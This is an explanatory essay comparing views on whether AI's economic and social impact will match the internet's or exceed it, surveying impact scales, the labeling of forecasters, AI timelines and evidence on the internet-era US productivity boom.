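# Will AI matter as much as the internet, or more? How the answer shapes AI timelines

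## What "as big as the internet" means

People who argue about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world often start from different views of how large the transformation will be. Some expect an internet-sized effect, meaning one of about the same order as the internet's effect on the economy and daily life. Some expect less, and some expect an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. The difference matters for forecasts of dates because people who expect effects of different sizes are predicting different events, even if they describe them in the same words.

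Benedict Evans and Demis Hassabis both think AI is a very big deal. Evans is an independent technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His most controversial opinion, according to the introduction to Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, is that AI matters as much as the internet or mobile, but no more. Hassabis runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. McDowell (2026), presenting a conversation with him at Stanford, reports that he thinks AI with general, human-like abilities could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

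Evans is less certain of his view than the podcast's summary suggests. Evans (2025) pointed out in *AI Eats the World* that people knew the physical limits of what the next year could bring for PCs, the web or smartphones, but nobody knows how much better large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could get. He expects AI to be "only" as big as the internet, but he hasn't proved that it can't be bigger.

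### The terms

Economists call technologies like electricity and the internet general-purpose technologies. The standard criteria come from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) restate them in *General Purpose Technologies*: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes it easier to invent and produce other things. Hassabis calls AI a general-purpose technology, and so does Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) in *AI and the Economy*. But calling a technology general-purpose implies very little about its size. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the discipline of chemical engineering as well as steam engines, electricity and the internet. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have all three properties to some degree, so general-purpose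 technologies differ from ordinary ones only in degree.

Transformative AI is a far more demanding idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. (Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving.) He admitted that this left a great deal to judgment, and added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of several ways:

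- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

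Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser put part of the blame on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the "second and third industrial revolutions". Those later revolutions usually refer to electricity and computing, so neither would count as transformative by his standard. But electricity spread while steam and factories were still having their effects, and the chart can't separate the effects of each invention. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone made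 a related complaint in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution".

LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by its abilities. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most non-physical work, though a definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia in 2016 required success at any intellectual task a human can do. Either can exist without the other. Karnofsky imagined a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, but still falls short of people in many other areas. AGI could also exist for years before firms reorganized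 enough for anyone to see a transition.

Because of that gap, we need two kinds of date. A capability date is the year when AI becomes able to do a stated set of tasks. An impact date is the year when AI has had a stated effect on the economy or society. Karnofsky's short definition has an impact date because it requires a transition to happen. The clause about jobs in his longer definition has a capability date because it concerns only what the systems could do. Muehlhauser's organization gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, but he noted that its effects might not reach the scale of the industrial revolution by then.

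Finally, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a defined AI event happens, so two people can give the same median year while forecasting different events. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which leaves roughly a third for later or never. These numbers are now of historical interest, but the essay shows how the event being forecast can shift. It defined transformative AI more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future", while the expert survey it listed as evidence had asked about human-level machine intelligence.

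### The Technological Richter Scale

The best-known single scale for comparing all these sizes is the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which the election forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage and argues with it in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The levels that matter for AI are those above 5, since levels 1 to 5 run from a half-formed thought in the shower to a product that matters within its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos.

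| Level | What Silver requires | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disruption within a field, with some ripples beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
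| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch, for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking over humans' dominant position on Earth |

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale. His scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for ten times the effect of the level below. Larger events are also rarer in proportion to their size, so 6s happen about ten times as often as 7s.

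On this ladder, an internet-sized AI is an 8. Silver's passage puts agriculture at 9 but doesn't place the industrial revolution. If the industrial revolution is also a 9, then Karnofsky's transformative AI starts at about 9 and Hassabis's "ten times" is a 10. Evans and Hassabis would then be two levels apart, a factor of a hundred.

One step in earthquake magnitude means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, but Silver's scale has no such quantity that could grow by a factor of a hundred. His criteria also change on the way up. At the low end he asks whether anyone has patented or bought the invention, in the middle how far it disrupts daily life, and at the top whether it ends a geological epoch. Nuclear weapons get a 9 largely because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, while the printing press gets the same score for its actual effects.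 The placements are also open to dispute. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology underneath cryptocurrencies, somewhere in the 7s. Mowshowitz ran a poll that matched it against various 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best.

The most important detail here is that electricity and the internet are both at level 8. When Mowshowitz polled his readers, electricity easily beat the internet, automobiles and air conditioning, and he thought they were right. A blogger's readers don't represent the public, and a poll like this ranks technologies without measuring the gaps between them. Still, Evans seems to see a gap too. The summary of his interview in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans* describes AI as the biggest change since the iPhone but not "the new electricity". Nobody can express that view in whole levels, because the internet and electricity share one. Decimals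 would help, since a technology at 8.0 and another at 8.9 differ almost eightfold, but the passage gives none for level 8. Two people who both say "AI will be an 8" could therefore still seriously disagree about how much it will matter.

### Yardsticks with units

Other measures of size cover less ground than Silver's, but somebody can go and collect the numbers.

One yardstick is extra productivity growth. Economists usually measure technology's contribution to growth by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens makes 2% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 2%. The size of a technology is the growth it adds each year, compounded over the years the effect lasts. An extra half a percentage point a year for twenty years leaves output about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. The extreme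 case is explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3%.

But productivity statistics miss much of the value of free products. A free search engine, for example, may be worth far more to its users than it adds to measured output. A second yardstick is therefore value to users, which economists can estimate by asking how much money people would want to give up a product, or by putting a price on the time it saves. Mowshowitz gives a casual example of the second method, an estimate by the AI model Claude that the microwave oven has saved $4.5 trillion worth of time. A chatbot's guess deserves little weight, but this one is in dollars and can be checked by redoing the calculation.

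Another measure is speed of spread, the share of households or firms using a technology a given number of years after it arrived. Jovanovic and Rousseau date electricity's arrival to 1894, around the opening of the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant, and find that nearly 70% of US households had electric service 35 years later. Personal computers spread through households at about the same pace, counting from Intel's 4004 chip in 1971. These results depend a good deal on the starting year, and Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that the choice is not obvious. For industry, they look for the year in which each technology reached a share of roughly 1% in the median sector.

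These yardsticks can give different answers. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with information technology as a whole, a wider category than the internet, using data that stop around 2001. Electricity was more pervasive, reaching the various manufacturing sectors at much the same time, while information technology spread quickly in some industries and slowly in others. But information technology improved faster, with the price of computing falling at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had. Patents and trademarks also rose more strongly in the computer era, yet the productivity slowdown was worse. The overall pattern made them optimistic about growth in the following decades, whereas the economist Robert Gordon had concluded in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity. Both positions were defensible on the evidence of the time. A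 claim that AI will be "as big as electricity" is similarly ambiguous unless the person making it specifies a yardstick.

### Size, speed and value

How large AI's effect will be, how soon it will come, and whether it will be good are separate questions, but people arguing about one often answer another.

Hassabis separates size from speed more clearly than most. In a podcast interview quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he says the change will be ten times as big as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast, unfolding over a decade instead of a century. He also sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. Taken literally, ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the change per year. A listener could accept any one of his numbers and reject the rest, for example by expecting AGI within five years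 but a century of slow adoption after it, or an enormous effect that starts decades from now. Size and speed can also vary separately when the effect is smaller. Two extra percentage points of growth a year for five years raise output about as much as half a point a year for twenty, but give workers and governments a quarter of the time to adjust.

A high score doesn't mean a technology is good, since nuclear weapons sit on the same level as the printing press. Silver separately charts how good or bad the outcome might be at each level AI could reach, and at level 10 he gives even odds between very good and very bad. Mowshowitz thinks the odds at that level are worse, but he expects a good outcome if AI stops at 8, so his pessimism depends heavily on how big he thinks AI will be. He also complains that most arguments for AI turning out fine are really arguments that it will never reach 10.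 He would rather people said outright that they expect about an 8.0 and would be very worried if they expected a 9 or more.

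## Who gets called a booster, a skeptic or a believer in rapid change

Benedict Evans called himself a centrist about AI in his Farnam Street interview. He expects a platform shift, his term for the technology industry moving its investment and new companies onto a new foundation. The May 2026 edition of his slides lists generative AI as the fifth such shift, after mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones, with a new one every ten to fifteen years. He thinks people will spend about that long building new products around AI, after which it will just be software, and he expects its effects on jobs and productivity to be much like those of the earlier shifts.

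Someone who calls AI a bubble will consider Evans a booster. He told Lenny's Newsletter in May 2026 that AI was going to change absolutely everything. He thought all of a big company's software might look radically different in three to ten years, and he advised workers to dive in completely.

Someone who expects AGI within a few years will think Evans sounds like a skeptic in the same interview. He compared AI today to the internet in 1997, when most of it didn't work yet. He was impatient with people on Twitter who think big companies will buy ChatGPT tomorrow and fire their staff within two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes another passage, in which Evans argues that if people use a product a couple of times a week at most, it hasn't changed their lives. When a developer wrote a viral post about how everything had changed since the autumn, Evans told readers of his 15 February 2026 newsletter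 to read it "not to agree, but to see the psychology". He says believers ask whether he understands how big AI is, and he answers that the internet and smartphones were quite a big deal.

In a September essay, *AI, tools and transformation* (2026), he explained why he expects companies to change slowly. AI makes it cheap to write software, but he thinks the hard part is knowing which software you need. A good divorce lawyer, for example, spends the day thinking about clients and cases, and doesn't notice which tasks a machine could do. If somebody does notice, everyone else still has to agree to the change. A better way of paying suppliers might involve as many as 500 people in five departments, so the company has to make a formal purchase, which takes about 18 months. This is a good argument that change will be slow, but it would work just as well if AI's eventual effect were ten times the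 internet's, so it doesn't support the claim that AI will be only as big as the internet.

Calling AI a bubble is a claim about whether investors will get their money back, not about how big AI will be. Evans himself suspects that companies selling AI models will end up like mobile networks, which carry 1,500 to 2,000 times as much data as in 2010 while their shares, he says, have been flat for 25 years. The internet kept spreading after 2000 even though many of its investors were ruined. So it's consistent to think that AI shares are overpriced and that AI will be as big as the internet.

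### "Only internet big"

Evans's central forecast sounds moderate beside claims that AI is a bubble, but it is close to the bottom of Mowshowitz's range. In 2024 Mowshowitz used nearly the same words as Evans, "only internet big", for the skeptics' case, which he also called the AI-fizzle world. In that world, AI would stop improving at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and people would spend a long time getting the most out of such models. He thought AI was certain to reach 8.0 on the Technological Richter Scale even without major improvements, and about 8.5 with the improvements he was very confident of. He thought any substantial advance beyond that would take AI into the 9s, and probably to a 10.

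Mowshowitz's followers read a great deal about AI, but they were split over whether it was safe to assume that AI would be at least as big as the internet. When he polled them on how advanced models would have to get for that to happen, only 45% thought GPT-5-level models would be enough.

AI companies have since gone well past GPT-5. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported on a model called GPT-6.2 in *AI #195*, and thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. So the fizzle he described in 2024 didn't happen. That counts only slightly against Evans, who took it as known in his November 2025 slides that models would get better. Evans's internet-sized scenario requires only that companies and customers change at their usual pace, whereas Mowshowitz's requires AI progress to stall.

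### How writers have sorted the camps

Public debate usually contrasts "doomers" with "optimists", but Yglesias (2024) argues in *What the AI debate is really about* that both labels are misleading. Few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, he wrote, and nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer". Most of the optimists don't expect anything extraordinary. They agree with people who call AI a bubble that it is the latest round of Silicon Valley's hype cycle, but they view that cycle more favorably. Yglesias calls these people "normalizers". None of them expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

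Yglesias's dividing line is useful, but it groups together normalizers with very different views. He says normalizers argue about AI the way everyone argued about crypto, the metaverse, mobile and social media, but those technologies differed greatly in impact. On Silver's scale, Mowshowitz put mobile phones at a 7 or possibly an 8, well above the blockchain. The label "normalizer" therefore covers both Evans and someone who thinks we'll have forgotten about chatbots in five years.

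Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a 2025 guide to the AI industry's utopian manifestos, divides the debate in almost the same way. It groups the manifesto writers with the doomers, because both think AI's power is unprecedented. It contrasts both groups with experts who see AI as the latest in a series of "normal" technologies like the PC, the internet and the smartphone.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, begin with size too. Their "transformationalists" think AGI is coming and will alter society profoundly, and their "skeptics" doubt it. They then divide each camp into strong and weak, and these words don't mean what a reader might guess:

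- Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, extends his law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.
- Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely but not guaranteed.
- Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different models. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fits S-curves, which level off, where Kurzweil sees exponential growth.
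- Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Margaret Boden.

"Strong" and "weak" therefore describe how much someone trusts or distrusts long-range forecasts. Evans looks like a strong skeptic by this definition, since he asks what anyone in 1997 would have gotten right about the internet. Modis's record gives strong skeptics some support. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92%. A strong skeptic in this sense still has no particular reason to expect AI's effect to be small, because someone who can't forecast the 2040s can't rule out a 10.

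Fisher and Severini argue that these disagreements come from different views of history and technological change, and that technical expertise can't settle them. That seems right for claims about the 2040s, but it's less convincing for forecasts a year or two ahead, because people can soon check those against what happened.

A 2023 LessWrong post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts people less by how big they expect AI to be than by what worries them most. Doomers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear that AI will end the world. Boosters, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, fear that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving it. Realists, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Gary Marcus, worry about what powerful people will do with AI. On most questions, two of these groups agree and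 the third disagrees. For instance, realists and boosters both think talk of extinction is a distraction, while boosters and doomers both think something like AGI could be a few years away.

The post uses this scheme to explain the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research threatens humanity's existence. LeCun and Mitchell both argued that it doesn't, but their arguments were hard to reconcile. LeCun thought AI would be enormously beneficial and that its dangers were technical problems engineers could solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become that dangerous in the near term. Sorting the debaters only into "for" and "against" obscures the fact that LeCun's view of AI was in some ways closer to his opponents' than to Mitchell's.

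In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, sorted skeptics into eight groups, mostly by profession and by what they object to. He was replying to the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had just divided the field into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley's groups include cognitive scientists who doubt that larger language models will learn to reason, artists and writers, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression, and "neo-Luddite" journalists. Marcus fitted so many of the groups that Riley gave him his own category.

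Riley asked whether the members of each of the eight groups think AI is fake or sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, who think AI may soon be abandoned like NFTs and the metaverse. Riley counts himself a skeptic and is friends with some of the people on his list, so he's not a neutral judge. But if he's even roughly right, you can know that somebody is an "AI skeptic" and still know little about how big an effect they expect AI to have. For example, many of the cognitive scientists think AGI is achievable, just not by making language models bigger.

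The most elaborate of these schemes is the most recent. Morris (2026), in *VET*, describes what people say about AI with three variables. Valence is how good or bad they think AI is, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to improve, spread and have an impact. She uses them to pick out four common narratives:

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
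|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Evans would come under Normalcy, along with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology. Morris usefully separates technical progress, adoption and impact, since a person can expect the first to be fast and the others slow. But none of her variables is the eventual size of the effect, so her scheme has no name for AI that works extremely well and takes fifty years to remake the economy.

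### Size against date

None of these schemes sorts people by both size and date. The table below does, using each person's own recent statements where possible.

| Expected size | Within about 15 years | Decades away | No date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the internet's | – | – | Ed Zitron, Amy Castor and David Gerard; Marcus, on generative AI |
| About the internet's | Evans; Andrej Karpathy, judging by GDP growth | Narayanan and Kapoor | – |
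| Above the internet's | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the AI 2027 team, Mowshowitz, Matthew Barnett | Ege Erdil | Mark Zuckerberg |

The bottom left cell is crowded partly because the heads of AI companies publish so much. Axios collected many of their statements. Musk said in 2025 that AI might be smarter than any single human at anything as soon as 2026. Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which means the early 2030s if "a few" is two or three. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten years. "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicted an impact over the next decade greater than that of the Industrial Revolution.

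Musk's and Altman's dates are for when AI will reach a certain capability, while the AI 2027 team's is for when it will have a certain impact. Altman could therefore be right about his date while the economy still looked much as Evans expects.

The top row is nearly empty, and its entries are the least well supported. Zitron, Castor and Gerard are there because of Riley's description of the neo-Luddites, and Marcus is there because of a 2026 post whose title, as quoted by Morris, calls generative AI a scam. Marcus expects more from other approaches to AI, so he might belong in a different row for AI as a whole. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post suggested that people in this row are hard to find because those who think AI is no big deal mostly don't bother to join the debate.

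Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is hard to place. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *AGI is still a decade away*, he forecast AGI in about ten years, yet he expects little visible change in GDP growth. Most people would put anyone who expects AGI in the bottom row of the table, but if size means extra growth, he belongs with Evans or even above him. His two expectations are compatible because growth of 2% a year already raises output by about 22% over a decade, and new technology has to supply much of that. AI could be very important by supplying most of technology's share of the next decade's growth, yet barely show up in the statistics because the growth rate would stay the same.

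Erdil is the opposite case. He and Barnett, both researchers at the forecasting organization Epoch AI, disagreed for four hours on a 2025 podcast about when US growth would pass 5% a year. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060. Erdil also expected explosive growth in roughly 30 to 40 years. These figures are approximate because they come from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (OscarD, 2025), an AI-generated summary posted by someone who hadn't listened to the recording.

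Erdil and Barnett disagreed mainly about agency, the ability to plan and carry out ordinary tasks. Erdil thought AI had made great progress in mathematics and coding without getting much better at this. One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 files, one of which contained a password. Under the rules, if a file was empty, every lower-numbered file was empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but the models of the time opened files at random. Barnett agreed that such failures were real but expected developers to fix most of them within years.

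### Where size doesn't decide the label

Labeling people only by the size of the impact they expect from AI would make everyone in the top row a skeptic, everyone in the middle row a centrist and everyone in the bottom row a believer. These labels predict reasonably well whom others will accuse of believing in a singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for human affairs to continue as before, but they work badly for almost everything else.

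Erdil and Barnett both expect growth that no rich country has sustained in modern times, but the summary calls Erdil "conservative" and even "bearish". Those labels make sense among colleagues whose timelines are twenty years shorter, though Evans's audience would think him an extreme enthusiast. The economist Robin Hanson is also hard to label. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, he thinks some sort of AI will eventually be enormously important but expects more modest effects in the near term, so he sounds like a skeptic when the question is what to do in the next five years.

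Andreessen is a booster who expects friction. *Slušaj čovjeka koji nam je uvalio kolačiće*, a Croatian news digest from Monitor.hr, reports that he called both optimists and doomers naive about how slowly institutions move. He expects bureaucracies, unions and state monopolies in education and health care to fight AI hard. Evans gives a similar account of how companies change, though he blames ordinary working habits more than resistance. Andreessen still counts as a booster because he promised an "intelligence takeoff" to unimagined heights in his 2023 manifesto.

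People who agree on size and date can also get opposite labels because they disagree about risk. Axios scores each manifesto for utopianism from 1 to 5. Altman's gets a 5, while AI 2027 gets a 0 or a 4 depending on which of its two endings the reader picks, human extinction or abundance. Size and date are the same in both endings, at least until the race between the United States and China is decided. Amodei can sound like a booster or a doomer depending on which of his essays someone has read, because he thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Morris cites his utopian essay as an example of Hype, and lists him, Altman and Hassabis among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, which she discusses under Doom. She allows that some signatories may have meant only that the risk wasn't zero.

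"Booster" is often an accusation about money. Axios suggests that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment may have no choice but to promise paradise. That incentive is a reason to check Altman's forecasts carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Self-interest can also explain too much, because critics can use it to account for warnings of enormous effects as well as promises of them. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen accusing some people who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would shut out their competitors. Evans has customers too, and he ended his interview with Lenny's Newsletter by offering, half-jokingly, to present to company boards.

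### Labels that moved

The same forecast can also get a different label a few years later. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, and he was arguing that people should take it seriously. In 2025, Erdil's dates for 5% growth and for explosive growth were also around 2060, but by then he was considered cautious. The two forecasts were for slightly different events, but they are similar enough to show how far expectations had shifted. Erdil's own estimate for AI that could do any remote job had moved from about 2064 to about 2055, because progress in mathematics and the AI companies' revenue had both exceeded his expectations.

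LeCun's label changed faster. In 2023 the LessWrong post listed him as a leading booster. By the end of 2024 Riley placed him next to the skeptical cognitive scientists, because he had said that language models "suck". LeCun could easily have believed in both years that AI will do enormous good and that language models won't get us there. His optimism stood out in 2023, when the argument was mainly about extinction, and his doubts stood out once people were arguing about whether bigger language models would lead to AGI. A single writer can also link the same people to different labels. Morris uses Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay as her main example of Normalcy and cites an earlier work of theirs among the arguments for Denial.

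One objection to all of these labels is that real people don't fit them. Commenters on the 2023 post immediately said that it had no place for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who say AI could be catastrophic but are building it anyway, and that Yoshua Bengio worries about both extinction and who will hold power. The post's author agreed, saying the scheme was meant for explaining the basic idea to friends and family and described positions better than people.

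These labels are fine for casual conversation but poor for forecasting, because they leave out the numbers a forecaster needs. Bengio argued the doomer side in the Munk Debate. A year later, Riley put him and LeCun beside the skeptics, because Bengio thought that language models were limited and that AGI might still follow from breakthroughs elsewhere. Both labels were reasonable, but you can't tell from either how large an effect he expected or in what year.

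## What the internet did to the economy, and how long it took

Nobody has isolated the internet's effect on the economy. It spread alongside cheap computers, so productivity statistics combine the effects of both, and they leave out much of the value of free online services. But economists have estimated parts of the internet's effect, and their estimates provide a rough benchmark for AI.

### When to start counting

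ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, carried its first message in October 1969. In 1983 it adopted TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that the internet still uses. Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, opened the World Wide Web to outsiders in 1991. The last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its backbone network. By 2000, about half of American adults were online, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

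| Starting point | Years until US productivity growth picked up (1995) | Years until half of American adults were online (2000) | Years until the productivity boom ended (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1969 | 26 | 31 | 35 |
| TCP/IP, 1983 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| World Wide Web, 1991 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| End of commercial restrictions, 1995 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The claims that the internet took 35 years to change the economy and that it took 13 may differ only in whether they count from 1969 or 1991. Counting from 1969 makes firms look slower than they were, because until the 1990s hardly anyone outside universities, government and the computer industry could use the network. But a 1991 start leaves out two decades of engineering that let the web spread so fast. 1991 is the better choice for measuring how long a technology takes to affect the economy once ordinary firms can use it, and 1969 for measuring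 the delay from the first working demonstration.

Broadband and smartphones came later still. Pew found that about half of American adults had broadband at home by 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone, and about half had a smartphone by 2013. By then the productivity boom had been over for years, so firms had gone through it without much of what people now think of as the internet.

### The productivity boom

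US output per hour grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.6% from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) followed the same pattern in official figures, which use slightly different periods. TFP grew by 0.7% a year in 1981–97, 1.7% in 1997–2005 and 0.4% in 2005–18.

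Official statistics showed no sign of the boom when it began. In early 1996, several months after the browser company Netscape went public, the Los Angeles Times reported that productivity growth had averaged 1% so far in the 1990s, slightly less than in the 1980s (*Productivity Grew a Modest 1.1% in ’95*, 1996). Economists also had trouble seeing the boom's end. Using data through 2006, *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) estimated trend growth at about 2.25% a year, with a range from 1.25% to 3.25%. The growth that followed was 1.3%, at the bottom of that range. The financial crisis can't have started the slowdown, because *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015) dates it to before the Great Recession.

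To estimate how much the boom raised output per hour, we have to guess how fast productivity would have grown without it. If it had grown at 1.3% a year, as it did in the following decade, the boom added 1.5 percentage points a year. Over nine years, that makes output per hour about 14% higher (1.015⁹ ≈ 1.14). If we instead use the 1.6% rate of the two decades before the boom, it added 1.2 points a year, and the gain is about 11%.

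The gain was a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Americans kept the extra output, but growth then returned to its old rate or below. A forecaster in 2000 could easily have assumed the boom would last thirty years. At 1.5 extra percentage points a year, that would have made output per hour 56% higher instead of 14%.

### How much of the boom was the internet?

The standard method for dividing up a boom like this is growth accounting:

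growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share of income × growth in workers' skills) + TFP growth

Economists calculate capital's contribution to growth separately for each kind of equipment. If computers account for 4% of all income and computing power per hour worked grows by 20% a year, computers contribute 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and skills. Information technology (IT) can add to capital's contribution when firms use more of it, and to TFP when the industries that make it become more productive.

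Oliner and colleagues got these results for US businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year:

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| Use of IT | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| TFP in industries that make IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Total from IT | 0.74 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| TFP in all other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

IT's contribution rose by 1.10 points in the late 1990s, slightly more than the whole increase in productivity growth. After 2000 its contribution fell back, yet productivity grew even faster. Oliner and colleagues credit IT with about two-thirds of the improvement in productivity growth from 1973–95 to 1995–2006, though averaging the figures in their table gives slightly under three-fifths. Either way, IT was adding about 0.7 points a year more than before, or about 8% of output per hour over eleven years.

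Economists identified IT as a major source of growth only after the investment boom of the late 1990s, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008). Early studies had concluded that IT was relatively unimportant.

Even the 8% covers all of IT, including accounting software, computers that design car parts, and chips that became cheaper for reasons unrelated to the web. The category closest to the internet is communications equipment. Its use and the productivity of the firms making it together added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth before 1995 and 0.19 afterwards, an increase worth about 1% of output over eleven years. That is too low for the internet as a whole, because it leaves out servers, software and any change in how firms worked.

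The faster TFP growth outside the IT industries is the hardest part to attribute to a cause. If a retailer used networks to run its warehouses with fewer people, the gain would appear in that row of the table. Fernald and Ramnath (2004), in *The acceleration in U.S. total productivity after 1995*, found that industries using IT, rather than those producing it, accounted for most of the acceleration in TFP since the mid-1990s. That is compatible with a large internet effect, but cost cutting may also have contributed. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s, which Oliner and colleagues take as a sign of cost cutting that firms couldn't keep repeating.

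Unusually strong demand in those years may also have contributed to the boom. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a short commentary from a Washington research organization, objects to giving the internet, reorganized distribution and similar changes 90% or more of the credit, and suggests something like 50% or 70% instead. That share of our 14% is 7% to 10%, which still covers all the technology and reorganization together.

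So the internet accounts for at most 14% of the boom. Most other rich countries got the internet at about the same time without a comparable boom, which is another reason to think the boom also depended on something particular to the United States. But the 14% limit applies only to measured output during the boom. It doesn't cover the years after 2004, when growth was slow but might have been even slower without the internet.

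### Places that got fast internet first

Another approach is to compare places with more and less internet access. But rich, fast-growing places buy more access, so in a simple comparison, growth that came before the access would look like a result of it.

Czernich and colleagues tried to get around this in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011), a study of rich countries from 1996 to 2007. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and television cables, so countries that already had dense networks of both could roll it out more cheaply. The economists used these networks to predict how far broadband would spread in each country along an S-shaped curve, then tested whether the predicted spread went with faster growth. They found that a 10-percentage-point increase in broadband penetration raised annual growth in GDP per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. They also found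 that GDP per person was 2.7% to 3.9% higher, on average, after a country introduced broadband than before.

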